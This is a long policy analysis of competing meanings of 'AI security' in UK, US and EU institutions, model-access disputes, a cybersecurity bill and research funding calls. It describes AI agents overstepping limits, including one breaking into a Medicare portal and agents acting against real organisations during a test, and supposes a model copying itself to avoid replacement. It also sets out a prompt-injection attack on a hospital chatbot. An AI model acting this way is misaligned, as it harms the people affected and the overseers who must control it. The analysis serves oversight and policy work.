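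The directors told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They thought it highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI might one day improve itself without human involvement. They concluded that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that AISI saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these methods would work for more powerful systems.

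A German blog, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), summarises figures on the use of AI in AI development. OpenAI reported that each of its researchers now directs AI agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. At Anthropic, AI leads 26% of research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. METR estimates that models are improving about twice as fast as a result.

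"Safety" would be the more usual word for this warning, since none of the three meanings of "AI security" covers it well. There is no attacker, and no computer network is the target. It could be called a matter of national security because the country might suffer, but so might every other country. The letter would have surprised a reader who believed in 2025 that AI safety was dead.

However, the people in the room don't seem to have been confused. Byrne asked separately about AI-enabled attacks and about systems that advance faster than anyone can make them safe. Burnham said that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. On control, he proposed four principles: human control at every level, openness from developers, independent checks and the use of AI for good. Neither man used the phrase "AI security" except in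 the institute's name.

### CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", but the center's founding text is more plainly about national security than AISI's agenda is. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick on Transforming the U.S* (2025) gives the center six tasks.

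The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is to work on guidelines for the security of AI systems, which falls under securing AI. Its voluntary tests of commercial models cover "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", much like the UK AI Security Institute's work on misuse. CAISI is also to compare American AI with that of adversaries, assess the state of international competition, and look for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. It is to work with other agencies, including the Department of Defense and the intelligence services. Finally, it is to defend American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation and help secure US dominance of AI standards, a task that treats AI as an asset. The list of tasks does not mention alignment or loss of control.

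As in Britain, people disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the old institute's core mission continuing under a new name, while Carvao (2025) saw the emphasis move from safety to secure innovation. Carvao also noted that Lutnick's language was somewhat contradictory. Lutnick complained that governments had used national security as a pretext for regulation and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, but then said CAISI would hold their systems to national-security standards.

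CAISI's work has followed the list fairly closely. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the Chinese developer's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that their security flaws and censorship might endanger developers, consumers and US national security. "Security" covers two different concerns here. A model that is easy to hijack endangers its users, wherever it was developed. A Chinese model's popularity abroad may also trouble American officials, even if nobody could hijack it. The headline combines these concerns, but the evaluation measures them separately.

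In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model yet, though still behind the leading American ones. In 2026 it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and, according to NIST, agreed to help evaluate AI that federal agencies plan to buy. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) describes agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing and research linked to national security. CAISI also does AI security work in the strictest sense. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how both institutes help Anthropic and OpenAI find and repair weaknesses in their systems.

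The two institutes worked together again in July 2026, when they tested Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, on the simulated company network that AISI had used for its study of open models. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models had done so in six and seven.

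Another test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The test gives credit for partial progress, so Kimi K3 earned its score even though it never reached the final stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached that stage for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

AISI and CAISI can use the same measurements for different purposes. AISI's July study compares open models with closed ones to estimate how many months defenders have. CAISI's charts compare American models with Chinese ones to show how far ahead the United States is. The leading open models were all Chinese and the leading closed ones American, so both comparisons produce much the same gap. The two gaps would differ if an American company released the best open model, because defenders would have less time by AISI's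 measure, while America's lead would be no smaller.

American work has since addressed loss of control again, in the October 2026 guidance on control incidents that NIST, CAISI's parent body, helped to write.

### The international network

The network that links these institutes has dropped "safety" from its name but has not added "security". Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), with the aim of advancing AI safety. A year later, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) places this in a series of similar changes.

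The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the change by referring to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and doesn't discuss either word. The UK became the network's coordinator at the same time. Whatever the motive, the new name describes the members' shared work of figuring out how to test models, without committing them to a view of which dangers matter. They were still using the name when they met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

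The members' names still differ, but this evidently did not stop AISI from agreeing in May 2026 to share research and good practice in testing with the Australian AI Safety Institute. Journalists sometimes mix the names up. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) refers to the next meeting of "AI Security Institutes", and in August Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) credited AISI's study of open models to the "AI Safety Institute". Both names were wrong, but readers could still have found the meeting and the study.

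## Who decides when the meanings conflict

If a testing institute, an intelligence agency and three ministers are all responsible for "AI security", the shared term could encourage each to leave some dangers for the others to handle, or two of them to make contradictory demands of the same company. But officials may also know which body does what and disagree about whose aims should come first.

### The bodies with a claim

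Britain and the United States each have several bodies that can claim responsibility for AI security. Some of their mandates come from legislation, others from a policy paper or a minister's statement.

| Body | Source of its role | What it does about AI | What it can require of AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | A government policy paper of 2023 | Tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Nothing; they share models voluntarily |
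| NCSC (UK) | It is part of GCHQ, which works under the Intelligence Services Act 1994 | Advises on defending networks and AI systems | Nothing; it gives advice |
| Dstl (UK) | It is an agency of the Ministry of Defence | Helps AISI assess science with peaceful and harmful uses | Nothing |
| AI, cyber and security ministers (UK) | Announcements of October 2026 | Lead the use of AI to protect government systems | Nothing yet; they can propose laws |
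| CAISI (US) | A statement by the Commerce Secretary in June 2025 | Tests American and foreign models | Nothing; it tests by agreement |
| National Cyber Director (US) | The National Defense Authorization Act for 2021 | Advises the president on cybersecurity policy | Nothing; the office can make requests |
| NSA's AI Security Center (US) | An NSA announcement of 2023 | Helps the armed forces and their suppliers secure AI | Nothing; it gives advice |
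| CISA (US) | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018 | Protects civilian government networks and helps operators of infrastructure | Little; it mostly gives advice |

These mandates overlap, which isn't necessarily a problem. Police and paramedics both attend car crashes, for example, and everyone knows that the paramedics treat the injured. Overlap blurs responsibility when nobody can tell who should act first, or when each body assumes that another is responsible.

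AISI and the NCSC overlap most clearly in AI for cyber operations. AISI measures how much models help attackers and defenders, and the NCSC advises organisations on the same subject. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, for example, discusses AI agents for defence and warns that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. The hackathons on government code suggest that the two bodies can divide this work without much trouble.

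It is harder to tell which British ministers are responsible. AISI developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Andy Burnham's new government disbanded in summer 2026. Saran (2026) reports in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that an urgent question about the change put ministers under pressure to clarify their strategy and funding for AI.

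By October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was issuing statements from the Cabinet Office, while Liz Lloyd, the cyber minister, was in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Muncaster reports that Narayan, Lloyd and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, were to lead the use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems. Jarvis would also lead a wider programme against cyberattacks, including those that use AI. In *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, given earlier that year at the NCSC's conference, Jarvis (2026) called on AI companies to join the government in a "generational endeavour". An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, which reports directly to the prime minister, leads the government's broader work on AI.

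Some people also hold more than one post. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, until then AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, would become vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the taskforce. This should help the two bodies keep each other informed, but it also gives the taskforce's security adviser a stake in AISI, whose future role the taskforce may have to consider.

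The term "AI security" can make a question to ministers vague. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the government planned to publish an "AI Security Strategy". Narayan's reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), began with emerging risks from AI, including very rapid progress that could transform society and national security. That is a reasonable answer if the question was about frontier AI, but someone who wanted to know about hijacked hospital chatbots would have done better to mention them in the question.

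The American mandates overlap too, but NIST, NSA and CISA agreed on definitions in their October guidance on control incidents. It is less clear how that voluntary guidance fits with a newly announced reporting requirement. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that on 9 October President Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents with their models. A company whose agent has made unauthorised payments would want to know whether that counts as a "security incident", which a more precise term would make clear.

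### The June directive

The most serious conflict of 2026 was about access to American models. It began with a ban that was not specific to AISI. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic said that the US government had directed it to stop foreign nationals from using its two latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Key (2026) says in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that the directive applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Key saw severe implications for the UK, because British companies that build products on American models would fall behind if such bans became frequent.

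Whatever the government's reasons, the directive restricted access to Fable 5 by nationality, so it would have stopped a Norwegian nurse from using it but not an American fraudster. This is a crude way to defend computer networks, since criminals live in every country. It makes more sense as a way to keep a valuable technology under national control, which fits the meaning of "AI security" that treats AI as a national-security stake.

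The directive also changed how a developer would interpret a later request from Washington, because after June Anthropic knew that the government was prepared to restrict its models by order.

### Seventeen days in autumn

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) adds that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

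Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic had made the earlier model, Mythos 5.1, available only to a set of American organisations. The company said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. A British official confirmed the White House's request to Bloomberg on 25 September.

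The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked the companies to wait. Speaking to Politico, a senior official in the Trump administration explained that the US did this partly to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, and partly "because they're American companies". The official said the US had followed this policy with every new frontier model.

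On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. The *Straits Times*, carrying a Reuters report, interpreted this as a softer American stance on international AI safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count 17 days between the report of the request and the return of access in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to parliament, that testing had resumed by 12 October. British officials had spent the previous weeks working with the developers and the US government to keep AISI's access, he said, including at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the September reports had been about OpenAI and Anthropic. His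 statement therefore confirms that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but it doesn't show which of the withheld models AISI received.

### What each government wanted

The American official's reasons involve different meanings of "AI security". The wish to secure US systems first concerns AI for cyber operations, and it rests on the same idea as AISI's study of open-weight models, that defenders need time. A small group of British testers would add little danger unless someone stole or leaked the model, or a test went wrong. A test going wrong is a real possibility, since AISI's agents acted against real organisations during an evaluation in 2026.

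A different kind of argument is that because the companies are American, their models are American assets, so the US government may decide which foreigners see them and when. This argument would apply equally to a model that was useless for hacking.

Britain wanted AISI to test models so that it could, in Narayan's words, "identify risks early, test safeguards, and help keep people safe". Testing safeguards is partly about securing AI, but AISI's other tests cover misuse and loss of control, which people usually call AI safety. Narayan also told parliament that the government couldn't rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own products.

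British ministers care about national advantage as well. In April 2026, the previous government's technology secretary argued that the country needed more control and leverage over AI for its national security. She cited AISI and Sovereign AI, a government unit that backs British AI, as examples of a government prepared to move quickly (DSIT, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*). *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes a description of frontier AI as "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power". Early access to the best models was also a kind of national asset for Britain, because an institute that sees them before release gives its government knowledge that most others lack.

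### Whether clearer terms would have helped

If the American and British governments had avoided the word "security", they would have understood each other, but both would still have wanted the models first. The White House would have said that the models came from American companies and that American agencies wanted to repair American networks before foreigners got the models. Narayan would have said that Britain wanted to learn what the models could do, and whether their safeguards worked, before the public got them.

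AISI's name doesn't seem to have mattered either. Muncaster describes the American restriction as blocking all testing bodies outside the US. If that is right, an institute with "safety" in its name would have lost access too. The official who spoke to Politico talked about American systems and companies, which doesn't suggest that American officials had mistaken AISI for an intelligence agency.

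Clearer terms might have helped Britain negotiate the length of the delay. Network repairs eventually end, so British officials could have asked which systems needed them and how many weeks they would take. They could also have offered to test the models in an American facility. But the nationality of OpenAI and Anthropic was not going to change. The official gave both the repairs and the companies' nationality as reasons for the delay, so a negotiator would have needed to find out which mattered more.

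The dispute was mainly a conflict of interests. It ended when the American government changed its decision, and nobody had to define any terms first.

AISI lost access because it had no legal power to make companies share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain that it depends on companies' goodwill and could get such a power only through legislation. But the White House had also only made a request. The two governments' requests were incompatible, and Anthropic, at least, appears to have followed its own government's. The June directive must have made that choice easier.

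If Britain had had the legal power to demand models, the companies would have weighed their options differently, though the result might have been the same. If British law had required a test before release and the White House had asked for a delay, OpenAI could have complied with both by postponing its British launch. British officials would have had their legal power, but British hospitals and software firms would have had to wait for the model. If the White House had issued an order, as it did in June, an American company would have had to obey it whatever British law required.

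Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who write in a personal capacity, would rather make AISI less dependent on early access. They suggest that it help British firms that test AI become trusted suppliers, partly through Inspect, AISI's free software for evaluating models, which testers in the US and elsewhere already use. They also want it to research *verification*, or ways to check developers' claims about how they built and ran a system. In an October statement, Narayan promised to explore what British experience in designing hardware could add to verification. Both proposals would give AISI useful work in the meantime, but neither would let it see an unreleased model that Washington wanted to hold back.

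### Plans for incidents with AI agents

When Narayan announced his plans on 12 October, the government had not decided what its rules were for. Four days earlier, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had described it as struggling to agree how far regulation should go and which risks it should address. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September some members of the House of Lords cited national security when they asked for an "AI kill switch", which would let the government turn off a dangerous system in an emergency.

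Part of the October package was straightforward cyber defence. Two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 departments, and the government would now extend the work. Its planning for AI agents was newer. AISI studies agents that escape control, and the NCSC helps organisations deal with cyberattacks, but the government had no settled plan for an agent that causes serious harm. Narayan said the government was taking the first steps towards such a plan with AISI, the NCSC and DCMS.

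The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains that existing plans may not be enough because an incident with AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are used to, and would take new expertise to handle. This is plausible. If copies of one agent run in a thousand companies and share a fault, they could all fail on the same afternoon, and someone would have to decide whether to ask the developer to switch them off.

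The October documents don't name the person who would decide. They mention three organisations that will help with the plan, and several ministers who have some responsibility for its subject. This gap in responsibility would exist whatever the subject was called, and the government has to choose someone to close it.

The documents also describe the danger in two ways. Narayan's statement refers to agents that "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions", while the Cabinet Office defines loss of control as autonomous systems evading human oversight. Suppose a model deletes a water company's backups because it misclassifies them as malicious. The model has acted beyond its instructions, but if engineers were watching and stopped it within a minute, it hasn't evaded oversight. A hospital or water company would need to know which description applies before deciding what to report.

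### Loss of control in a cybersecurity bill

The government also proposed to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in parliament, to deal with loss of control. UK Parliament dates the bill's first version to 12 November 2025. The bill strengthens the cybersecurity duties of organisations that run essential services, such as health care, energy and drinking water, and of some of their technology suppliers.

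In February 2026 the government resisted putting AI in the bill. In a committee debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, a minister asked a colleague to withdraw amendments on AI and incident reporting. The minister called the bill "technology-agnostic" and argued that naming one source of risk would give it undue priority over others. On AI risks, the minister pointed to the government's other work, "not least in the AI Security Institute".

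The minister's argument has some merit. A hospital that can't open its patient records needs the same help whether a criminal, a faulty update or an AI agent caused the problem, and staff may not know the cause when they make the report. But AISI is a weak substitute for a legal duty, because it can't make a developer explain what its agent was doing.

By October the government had changed its position. Narayan told parliament that it was considering how the bill could protect against "AI cyber and loss of control risks", for example by having near misses reported, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations, and properly reviewing AI incidents. A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and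 stop them from happening again. Regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

The amendment could close a gap. Without it, a water company whose pumps fail because of Ferret might have to report the failure, but the developer would have no particular duty to explain why Ferret caused it. An investigator needs both the company's account of what happened to its pumps and the developer's records of Ferret's training and behaviour. The same would apply if an agent broke into a British health database the way OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal.

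Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks the amendment goes much further. Smith argues that if an energy company or data centre uses a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, even if it is based abroad. Ministers would then have broad discretion to inspect the developer, test its systems or require it to run tests, and could punish a refusal. Smith objects that parliament would have very little time to examine this power, and warns that it could slow access to foreign models, which matters because Britain has no general-purpose developer and defenders need these models too. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU.

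Smith is a critic of the clause, and its reach will depend heavily on the regulations. If Smith has read the clause correctly, it would give ministers something like the legal power to test models, which AISI lacks, through a law about essential services. The worry about access deserves attention, but it isn't a decisive argument against British powers, because the White House caused the autumn delay when AISI had no power over anyone.

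That route leaves out some of the danger. Suppose Ferret, while still in its developer's laboratory, copies itself to another of the company's servers to avoid being replaced. Most people who use the phrase "loss of control" would apply it here, and AISI's researchers would want to hear about it. But no hospital has lost a service, and no network outside the company has been harmed. A law built around essential services might not cover the developer unless one of those services already depended on the company. Persuasion and manipulation by chatbots are even further from the bill's subject.

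Incident reports may also go to the wrong people. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) describes an initial notification within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, both of which would go to a regulator and the NCSC. It doesn't mention AISI as a recipient. A water regulator may be unable to tell whether a model misunderstood an instruction or worked around a restriction on purpose, and AISI has people who could. Unless the regulations or an agreement between the bodies bring AISI in, a report about loss of control could go to experts on intrusions when the problem is the model's own behaviour.

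The bill would also cover significant incidents that affect the security of a system without interrupting the service. This may already include some near misses, such as an agent that obtains a password for a hospital's records but does nothing with it, but covering others would need a new definition. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, as reported by Muncaster, says that mandatory reporting will also depend on which organisations it covers and what counts as "frontier". She adds that companies have to monitor what their agents do as they run, because someone has to notice an incident before it can be reported.

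One of the October changes again concerns national security. Telecompaper reports that the government wants to limit international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea belong to the network of institutes that the UK coordinates, but they are not on that list. If the limit applies to reports about AI agents, British officials might be unable to warn institutes in those countries that a model they are testing is faulty.

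The amendment lets the law cover loss of control where an essential service is involved, which is an improvement on a voluntary arrangement. But using a cybersecurity bill makes it easier to overlook cases that involve no such service. Ministers could avoid much of the ambiguity if the regulations defined loss of control separately, instead of treating it as a kind of cyberattack, and specified who investigates it.

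They still have time to do so. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December 2026. It was not yet law, and the consultation on the detailed rules was still to come.

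## What funders mean when they call for AI security research

When a funder calls for "AI security" research, researchers who understand the term differently may propose the wrong work or not apply at all. Eight British and European calls and programmes, dating from 2024 to 2027, show how much funders explain what they mean by the term.

### The EU's separate topics

The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (ECCC), an EU body that runs calls for cybersecurity projects, mostly avoids ambiguity about "AI security" by giving each topic its own description and budget. ECCC's *Cybersecurity* (2026) offered €21.2 million for the topic SecureAI. Projects had to secure AI systems by making them more resistant to attacks such as disguised inputs, hidden back doors and poisoned training data. A project on a model that looks for intruders on a bank's network would have qualified only if it addressed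 attacks on the model itself.

A year earlier, ECCC's *Increased Cybersecurity* (2025) offered €40 million for using generative AI in cybersecurity. CORDIS's *Generative AI for Cybersecurity applications*, an entry in the EU's research database, gives examples such as writing rules to detect attacks and taking malware apart to see how it works. These are defensive uses of AI for cyber operations.

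That topic could still mislead an applicant, though through the word "adversarial" rather than "security". It covers AI that protects systems against cyberattacks, "including adversarial AI attacks". A specialist in adversarial machine learning would probably take this to mean attacks on AI models, but it could also mean attacks that an adversary carries out with AI. The two readings would admit different projects. The longer description gives some support to the second, because it mentions threats from generative AI that defenders find hard to tell apart from human activity.

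The EU plans a similar topic for 2027, described in CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity applications*. Projects will develop AI that detects and responds to cyberattacks, and must also deal with attacks on that AI. This is where Defend and Secure overlap in NIST's draft. The budget is €24.8 million, according to *HORIZON EUROPE*, a page by the consultancy Welcomeurope, and the topic opens on 2 March 2027, according to VistaGare's *Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity applications* (2026).

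Another EU call combines two meanings of "AI security". ECCC's *Deploying Strategic Cyber Capabilities Across Europe* (2025) offered €15 million for "Cybersecure tools, technologies and services relying on AI". According to *Digital Europe*, a page by the Dutch enterprise agency RVO, projects could either improve how national authorities gather intelligence on cyber threats or improve the security of AI tools. The budget doesn't show how much each will get.

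Of the €101 million for these four topics, €64.8 million is for AI in cyber defence, €21.2 million is for securing AI, and the €15 million in the joined call could go to either. Securing AI will therefore get between 21% and 36% of the total, depending on how the joined call's money is divided. This excludes whatever the 2027 projects spend on protecting their own tools.

The SecureAI topic funds research on the security of AI models, and national security enters only through the rules on who may apply. The full text, *Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems (SecureAI)*, admits only organisations based in EU member states and associated countries, and excludes those controlled from outside them. The stated reason is to safeguard the EU's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy, and security". A Spanish company with an American owner therefore could not take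 part, even if it had a strong defence against poisoned data.

### Broader calls in Britain

British funders have used the phrase "AI security" more freely. The Alan Turing Institute's *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* (2024) is a call for AI security research from the country's national institute for AI and data science. It defines "AI", because people interpret that term in several ways, but it doesn't define "AI security". Applicants had to explain how their proposal related to a long numbered list of topics.

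Much of the list is about securing AI. For example, the institute wanted to know whether someone who has only a model's weights can reconstruct its training data, and whether compressing a model to fit on a phone makes it easier to attack. Other topics are about AI for cyber operations, such as which new abilities would help attackers more than defenders. The list also includes reducing hallucinations, which are false statements that nobody intended the model to make. This is a safety problem by a strict definition, but researchers working on it could see from the list that the institute was interested.

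The Alan Turing Institute also told applicants that technical research on the threat AI poses to networks would not be its main focus in the first year. Its reasons were that much of this work was speculative and might be sensitive.

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a public-private partnership that the government launched in 2024, is harder to classify. TechRound reports that it had £8.22 million in government funding and describes it as a project to strengthen cybersecurity with AI. LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* states that its purpose is to strengthen national security and defence while supporting commercial advantage. But LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* lists three areas, AI supply chains, AI agents and AI infrastructure, and its descriptions of them are mainly about securing AI.

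These accounts can all be true. National security is the reason for the spending, and one partner, Queen's University Belfast, does work on security technologies that use AI. But applicants need to know what a particular call is for. Plexal, which runs LASR's work with industry, was fairly specific when it invited small firms to work on AI supply chains. It wanted ways to establish where AI components come from, protect the integrity of models throughout their lifecycle, and deploy and monitor AI securely in critical national infrastructure.

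AISI's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, gave "AI security" the least specific meaning. It had £5 million in total, according to Grants Online's *New £5 Million Fund for Research on AI Security (UK / Worldwide)*. Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists the fund's four "critical AI security challenges" as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Only safeguards clearly belongs to one of the term's three meanings. The UK government's press release said the fund would focus on areas critical to national security. In UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, called alignment and human oversight "key open questions in technical AI safety".

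AISI's *Grants* adds that proposals on other topics were welcome if they were relevant to safe and secure AI. This scope covered nearly all serious work on the dangers of AI, so a researcher was unlikely to lose a grant by misunderstanding "AI security". But it also gave assessors little reason to rule a proposal out, so more depended on which eligible subjects they preferred.

AISI's larger programme, the Alignment Project, has a clearer name. It opened in July 2025 and funds research that contributes to "AI alignment and control", according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides this into two questions: how to stop AI systems from doing things that endanger "our collective security" even when they try, and how to design systems that don't try. Most people would call this AI safety, and a researcher can recognise it from the description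 without knowing why an institute with "security" in its name funds it.

The project began with £15 million from a coalition that included AISI, its Canadian counterpart, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Its grants typically ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. AISI announced another £12 million alongside the first 60 awards, bringing the total to £27 million, more than five times the size of the Challenge Fund.

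A funder with "safety" in its name may also fund security research. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) asked for research on how to use AI safely in cybersecurity, so a security analyst who ignored the fund because of its name would have missed a relevant call.

### The eight calls compared

The last column is a judgement, and the broader programmes don't fit neatly under any one meaning.

| Call or programme | Funder | Sum | Words that set the scope | Eligible work | Closest meaning |
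|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security call, 2024 | Alan Turing Institute | £50,000–£200,000 per project | "in the defence and/or national security context" | Attacks on models and data; safeguards; tests of models' abilities in cyberattacks | Securing AI, with some AI for cyber operations |
| LASR, since 2024 | UK government and partners | £8.22 million from the government | "threats to and from AI" | Security of AI supply chains, agents and infrastructure | Securing AI, for reasons of national security |
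| Challenge Fund, 2025 | AISI | £5 million | "relevant to the safe and secure development of AI systems" | Safeguards, control, alignment, societal resilience and other topics | Securing AI in part; otherwise AI safety |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | AISI and partners | £15 million, later £27 million | "AI alignment and control" | Systems that don't attempt dangerous actions, or can't carry them out | None; AI safety |
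| Generative AI for Cybersecurity applications, 2025 | EU | €40 million | "reinforce cybersecurity using AI technological components" | AI that detects attacks, responds to them or checks compliance with rules | AI for cyber operations |
| Cybersecure tools relying on AI, 2025–26 | EU | €15 million | "Cybersecure tools, technologies and services relying on AI" | Intelligence on cyber threats, or protection of AI tools | AI for cyber operations or securing AI |
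| SecureAI, 2026 | EU | €21.2 million | "strengthen the resilience of AI systems and algorithms" | Defences against disguised inputs, back doors and poisoned data; privacy | Securing AI |
| AI for Cybersecurity applications, 2027 | EU | €24.8 million | "including addressing adversarial AI risks" | AI that defends networks and withstands attacks on itself | AI for cyber operations, with securing AI as a condition |

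### The National Academies meeting

An American meeting in April 2026, held before any funding was offered, had a narrower scope. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to gather experts to identify research priorities. The National Academies' agenda, *Securing AI Systems* (2026), limits the subject to "securing machine learning and AI-enabled systems". The organisers' welcome letter calls the event "AI Security", so they evidently used the phrase to mean securing AI.

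They still set aside 100 minutes on the first morning to define AI security. The session was meant to distinguish it from traditional cybersecurity and AI safety, and to find a shared vocabulary for research and policy. The panellists came from the chipmaker Qualcomm and two universities. A programme manager from DARPA, the US military's research agency, was to lead the discussion with the audience.

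Later sessions covered more practical questions, such as which established security principles also work for AI. One of these is *least privilege*, which means giving each program only the access it needs. This is fairly easy for a program that prints payslips, but harder for an agent that works out its own steps, because nobody knows in advance what access it will need. The engineer has to either limit the agent's usefulness or give it more access than is safe.

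The scope allowed some neighbouring subjects. One of the opening talks was about AI's role in cyber operations, and the organisers wanted to examine risks in drug discovery and financial services. But a proposal on export controls for chips, for example, would clearly have been out of place.

The definition could affect later funding, because the opening speakers included Ellen Zegura, who is responsible for NSF's AI funding strategy, and the final session was about research priorities and "strategic investments". But the agenda shows only what the organisers planned, and the participants may still have had several definitions after a morning's discussion.

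### A proposal on prompt injection

Suppose a university team wants to protect a hospital chatbot from prompt injection. The chatbot reads letters from patients, and an attacker could hide an instruction in a letter to disclose another patient's records. The team plans to label all text as either instructions from staff or material to read, and to train the model to obey only the instructions from staff. The team needs £180,000 for six months.

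The Challenge Fund would have been the easiest choice. The work belongs under safeguards, AISI's research agenda already covers hidden instructions, and the sum is within the limit. Universities outside Britain could apply too.

The Turing Institute's list includes robustness to "adversarial prompts", so the subject fits there too. But the institute wanted a theorist to lead each project, accepted only British universities and research institutes, and expected a link to defence or national security. To make that link, the team could replace the patients' letters with field reports that a military assistant reads. The method would hardly change, but the hospital would have to wait for somebody to adapt it back to letters.

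SecureAI covers attacks that "manipulate inputs", which includes prompt injection, although the text doesn't use the term. The main obstacle would be the size of the grant, which Island.is' *Applications open for Horizon Europe cybersecurity grants* (2026), an Icelandic government page, gives as €3–4 million. A team that needs £180,000 would have to join a much larger project. The joined EU call also allowed work on the security of AI tools, but its purpose was to develop and deploy products, which suits a company with a working filter better than a team with an untested idea.

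LASR's 2025 programme on agents covered systems that use tools and make decisions with some independence. A proposal about a chatbot that only answers questions would fit poorly. If the chatbot could also book appointments, a hidden instruction might make it cancel them, and the proposal would fit much better. LASR's call on supply chains would probably not suit the team, because a patient's letter isn't a component of the AI.

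The hospital chatbot would almost certainly not qualify under the EU's 2025 and 2027 topics on AI for cybersecurity, because it doesn't defend a network. The same method might qualify if the team used it to protect Ferret, the imaginary code checker, from hidden comments. Protecting such a tool is one of the requirements of the 2027 topic.

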